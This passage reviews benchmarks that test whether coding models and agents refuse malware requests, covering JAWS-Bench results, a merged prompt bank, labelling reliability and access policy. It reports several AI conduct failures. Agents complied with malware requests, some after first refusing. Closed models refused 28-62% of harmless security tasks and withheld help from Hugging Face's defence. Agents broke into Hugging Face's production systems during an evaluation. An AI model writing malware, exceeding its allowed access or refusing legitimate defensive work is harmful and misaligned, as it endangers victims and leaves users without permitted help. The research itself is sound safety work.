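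With an empty workspace, the agents accepted about 61 of every 100 requests but produced only 27 harmful programs that ran from start to finish. Compliance depends mostly on willingness, while a working program also takes skill. GPT-4.1 looks far safer than Llama 3.1 70B by compliance (33% against 74%), but the two produced programs that ran at nearly equal rates (19% and 23% of cases).

The gap between compliance and working code is widest in the one-file setting. The agents complied more often than they did with an empty workspace, but only 4% of the tasks ended in a program that ran. In about half of the attempts, the agent had trouble using the editing tool to insert the missing code. These failures are not a reliable safeguard, since a more skilful agent that complied as often would produce more working malware.

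The 27% is only a rough guide to how often the agents produced usable malware. The judge's instructions count an empty workspace or an unfilled gap as a refusal, so some recorded refusals are really failures to complete the task. A program passes the last stage if it finishes without an error, which does not prove that it would harm anyone. A backdoor that waits for a connection might work as intended but fail this test because it never finishes.

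Saha and colleagues compared their judge model's labels with human labels for 100 results and found only three differences, although they did the human labeling themselves. They also examined 50 cases judged by the agent that ran the programs, and it was right in all of them.

They also compared agents with the same models answering directly, using the 80 prompts that contain openly malicious terms. On average, the agents produced harmful results for 45% of the prompts and the models alone for 31%. Some agents refused at first and then wrote the program in a later step. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with 34% when answering directly and 15% as an agent, partly because the agent often stopped to ask questions and there was no user to answer them.

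The newest model in the study, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, ran in OpenAI's Codex agent. It complied with 41% of the prompts in the empty-workspace setting and produced harmful results for 28%.

Saha and colleagues told five of the agents to check both the request and the files for possible harm before starting work. In the setting with several files, compliance fell by 19 to 43 points for four of them and hardly changed for the fifth, which used Qwen3. But JAWS-Bench, like RMCBench, cannot measure false refusals, so it is unknown whether this instruction also makes agents refuse more harmless requests.

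## The 2026 review and the merged prompt bank

By spring 2026 many public datasets existed, but their results were hard to compare because each had its own mix of requests, list of malware types and scoring rule. To address this, Young and Moody, of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed thirteen datasets and merged requests from eight of them into one labelled collection, which they call a prompt bank.

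### How the review chose its datasets

On 5 and 6 May 2026, Young and Moody searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and other academic databases. They also checked about 190 references in the papers they found, and read 30 candidates in full. A dataset qualified if it tested coding models or agents, measured whether they refuse to write malicious software, and had prompts that were public or described in detail.

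The review did not apply these rules evenly. It left out AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, because only about ten of its prompts involve cybercrime, but it included JailbreakBench, a general jailbreak test that also contributes about ten requests. The reviewers learned of ASTRA, a dataset of almost 2,000 prompts on Hugging Face, only when its lead author emailed them a few days later. Their search may have missed other public datasets too.

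Earlier sections have covered eight of the thirteen. Besides JailbreakBench, the rest are:

- CySecBench, the largest, has 12,662 prompts about ten types of cyberattack, all written by language models.
- CIRCLE has 1,260 requests that would make a code interpreter use up its own processing power, memory or disk space.
- ASTRA has 1,995 requests for malicious code, many of them presented as professional work such as a security audit.
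- Scam2Prompt has 1,559 ordinary-looking programming requests that led models to write code containing links to scam websites.

### Reliability, licences and access

None of the thirteen teams published Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of how far independent raters agreed on which responses were refusals. Young and Moody also describe human baselines as absent across the field, which is too harsh, because CyberSecEval, RMCBench, MalwareBench and JAWS-Bench all compared automatic labels with human ones. But these papers did not report how often their human readers agreed, so some of the automatic judges' apparent errors may be cases on which people would also disagree.

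Young and Moody found no clear licence for five datasets (RMCBench, MCGTest, MalwareBench, Scam2Prompt and JAWS-Bench) where they looked, though the repositories may contain terms. This matters most to companies, which need to know whether they may use the data commercially. Even a stated licence can be unclear. The review lists RedCode under a licence that permits any use with credit, but Young and Moody write in *Code as a Weapon* that RedCode's creators attached research-use terms.

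No team has a documented takedown policy for dangerous material, but four have public pages for reporting problems, which people could use to request removal.

Young and Moody also conclude that none of the thirteen datasets restricts access, but they describe MOCHA's test sets as a gated release on Hugging Face and report that its creators supply the training examples only on request. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody also list MCGMark, the project behind MCGTest, as gated, although the review's table lists MCGTest as open. One passage of the review limits the claim to the datasets' first release, which might make it true, but the claim is wrong as a description of access in 2026.

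### Which attacks the datasets cover

Young and Moody combined the datasets' lists of malware types into 22 categories and estimated the number of prompts in each. By their estimates, both of Hugging Face's examples are well covered. Backdoors share a category with trojans and remote-access tools, and at least seven datasets have prompts in that category. Many datasets also cover denial of service.

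The estimates for denial of service are less reassuring than they first appear, because most of the prompts come from CIRCLE and CySecBench. CIRCLE's requests would overload the interpreter's own computer, whereas the example in the Hugging Face post was a tool for attacking someone else's server. Many of CySecBench's prompts ask for information instead of a program. The denial-of-service categories in RedCode and MalwareBench are smaller but fit the post's example better. The estimates are also rough, because Young and Moody assumed an even spread across malware types for four datasets with no published counts by type.

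Few prompts cover attacks on firmware, the software built into devices. There are about 50, all from ASTRA. Only CySecBench and ASTRA cover attacks on hardware and on internet-connected devices. Only RedCode and ASTRA cover supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on. Five datasets include prompts about keeping access after a break-in, but these are not a large share of any dataset.

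Some of these gaps may not be worth filling with more prompts of the same kind. Young and Moody point out that a firmware attack usually requires a copy of the device's software and debugging equipment, so a one-message request is a poor way to test for it.

### Sorting requests for code from requests for knowledge

The prompt bank separates requests for programs from requests for information, which AdvBench mixes. Five judge models label each request "code" or "knowledge", and a label needs at least three votes. For example, a request for a working keylogger, which records what someone types, counts as code, while a request to explain how keyloggers work counts as knowledge.

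For the first release, Young and Moody took 3,133 requests from RMCBench, MalwareBench, AdvBench and a filtered part of CySecBench. The judges classed 1,618 as requests for code, and 1,554 of these remained after a final quality check. The second release added ASTRA, Scam2Prompt, RedCode and JailbreakBench. It has 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge, plus four on which the judges reached no majority. Both releases include only the 320 direct requests from MalwareBench, not the disguised versions.

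For the second release, Young and Moody replaced most of the commercial judge models with free or openly available ones. They then compared the two panels on the 3,133 requests both had judged, and the labels matched for 94.45%. Where both panels reached a clear label, 97.6% matched, and Cohen's kappa (the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) was 0.952.

Young and Moody stress that the panels had no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both. GLM-5.1, on the second panel, was the successor to a judge on the first. Both panels also received the same instructions and eight examples. The match is still good evidence that different models can apply those instructions consistently, but it does not measure whether models refuse the two kinds of request at different rates.

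More than half of the mismatches involve 98 requests that *Code as a Weapon* counts as unresolved in the first release. In the paper on that release, Young and Moody report no unresolved requests, but their breakdown of the votes has 98 requests in the weakest group. Some of these had only two votes for the winning label, so the three-vote rule should have excluded them.

### Why kappa can be near zero when judges agree

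Across all requests, Fleiss' kappa was 0.876 for the first panel and 0.767 for the second. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement and higher values as "almost perfect". The formula is:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of judge pairs that gave a request the same label, averaged over all requests. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions.

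Suppose pairs of judges agree 98% of the time and half of all labels are "code". Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96. Now suppose they agree just as often but 99% of the labels are "code". Chance agreement rises to 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, and kappa becomes (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01.

The judges in the second case may be just as good. But almost any two judges who nearly always answer "code" will agree 98% of the time, so their agreement is no evidence that they can tell code from knowledge. The figures for the second release show that four of the bank's sources have this problem.

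| Source | Code | Knowledge | Observed agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,993 | 2 | 92.5 | −0.020 |
| Scam2Prompt | 971 | 406 | 90.1 | 0.768 |
| CySecBench | 702 | 1,118 | 83.9 | 0.664 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 97.5 | −0.012 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 0 | 98.9 | −0.006 |
| RedCode | 160 | 0 | 85.0 | −0.081 |
| AdvBench | 123 | 393 | 96.3 | 0.910 |
| JailbreakBench | 6 | 4 | 95.6 | Too few requests |
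| All | 4,748 | 1,923 | 90.4 | 0.767 |

Young and Moody recommend reporting observed agreement alongside kappa when labels are this lopsided. The same advice would apply to refusal labels, since a model that refuses nearly everything also produces nearly uniform labels.

The 2026 review attributes the fall in overall kappa, from 0.876 to 0.767, to the harder requests in the new sources. That can't be the whole explanation, because kappa also fell on the old sources, from 0.775 to 0.664 for CySecBench and from 0.942 to 0.910 for AdvBench. One of the new judges, NVIDIA's Nemotron, often disagreed with the other four, and without it the overall kappa would be 0.832.

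### What the prompt bank cannot measure

All of these kappa values measure agreement about requests, not how reliably anyone can tell whether a model refused, which was the main weakness Young and Moody found in the thirteen datasets. A researcher who uses the bank still has to collect responses, score them and check the scoring.

The labels also have no human baseline, though Young and Moody plan to have people label a sample of 300. Five models could agree with one another and still differ from careful human readers. In the review, Young and Moody cite a study in which GPT-4's safety ratings had a correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings. The median human annotator in the same study reached 0.51, according to the paper on the first release.

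Scam2Prompt causes a more serious problem. The judges decided whether each request called for code, not whether it was malicious, and Scam2Prompt's requests look innocent by design. A model should respond to them by writing the program without the scam link, so refusing would be a false refusal. Yet 971 of them are among the bank's 4,748 supposedly malicious requests. A model that helped with these and refused all the others would have a refusal rate of 79.5%, while a model that refused everything would score 100% and look safer. Every entry in the bank names its source, so researchers can remove the Scam2Prompt requests.

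ASTRA supplies another 42% of the code requests, so it strongly affects any overall refusal rate, as the mix of tasks does in RMCBench. Its professional cover stories raise the question of how much a user's stated purpose should count. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that it should count for little because attackers can lie. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, including searching cloud storage for passwords and deleting logs. The models refused the request with an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other.

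Linder and colleagues propose rating requests by how much of an attack the model would carry out, the possible harm, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. The bank's two labels capture little of this information. A short script may do no damage, while a detailed explanation could provide the hardest part of an attack. But Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating single requests can miss attacks split into steps, like those in MOCHA.

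### Open release or gated access

Young and Moody gated access to the prompt bank. For the second release, they approve each applicant by hand, and the licence forbids using the data to develop systems that generate malware. They argue in the review that open release removes one of the few obstacles to bulk copying by attackers. The argument is strongest for datasets that contain more than plain requests. RMCBench and JAWS-Bench include malicious code, and other datasets include jailbreaks that have worked on real models. Someone could also train a harmful model on the requests, a risk Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged for their own data.

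The case for open release starts with Hugging Face's original aim of letting small developers run the same tests as large ones. Open data also lets anyone check a published score or look for badly chosen prompts without needing a maintainer to answer an application. A plain request for a backdoor is of little use to an attacker, who could easily write the same request.

Gating the merged bank gives limited protection because most of its prompts are already public elsewhere. For the first release, Young and Moody planned to publish the labels openly, which would let others rebuild much of the bank from its sources. A reasonable compromise would be to publish plain requests and restrict working malware and effective jailbreaks. The review similarly recommends gating mainly the datasets most likely to produce working malware.

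### Tests of current models

JAWS-Bench, from October 2025, still appears to be the newest open dataset devoted to malware requests. Young and Moody's search, which covered work up to May 2026, found no later one. In November 2026, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a paper on a method for keeping models safe during training, still cited RMCBench and MalwareBench as the tests for malicious code generation.

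No research paper seems to report scores for the leading models of late 2026 on any of the thirteen datasets or on the prompt bank. Young and Moody's study of thirteen coding models might have helped, but it appears to be still unpublished. Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, may also contain scores, but outsiders can compare other models with those results only if the developer has published the test prompts.

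*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test, though it covers a related problem. The researchers gave ten leading models 430 pieces of software with known vulnerabilities. For each one, the model had to explain a flaw, demonstrate it, and write an exploit that uses it for an attack. The researchers counted explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Three security experts rated the demonstrations from 1 to 4 by how close each would bring someone to a working attack, and ratings of 3 or 4 counted as risky.

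Unlike the thirteen teams in the review, Saebo and colleagues reported how often their experts agreed. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on safe versus risky 82.4% of the time. An experiment with two models supports the distinction between safe and risky. When given a demonstration rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a working exploit in 26 of 27 cases, up from 15 without it. Demonstrations rated 3 also helped, though less for this model (17 of 24 cases, up from 14).

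Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, rarely refused. Among tasks whose results could be checked automatically, they completed 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

These results do not show how the same models would respond to a request for ransomware or a botnet. Saebo and colleagues also assume that a model should refuse every exploit, which is debatable. Security testers write exploits for clients who request them, and some of the tasks come from hacking competitions.

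The high rate of false refusals is harder to dispute. Hugging Face ran into the problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents broke into its production systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.
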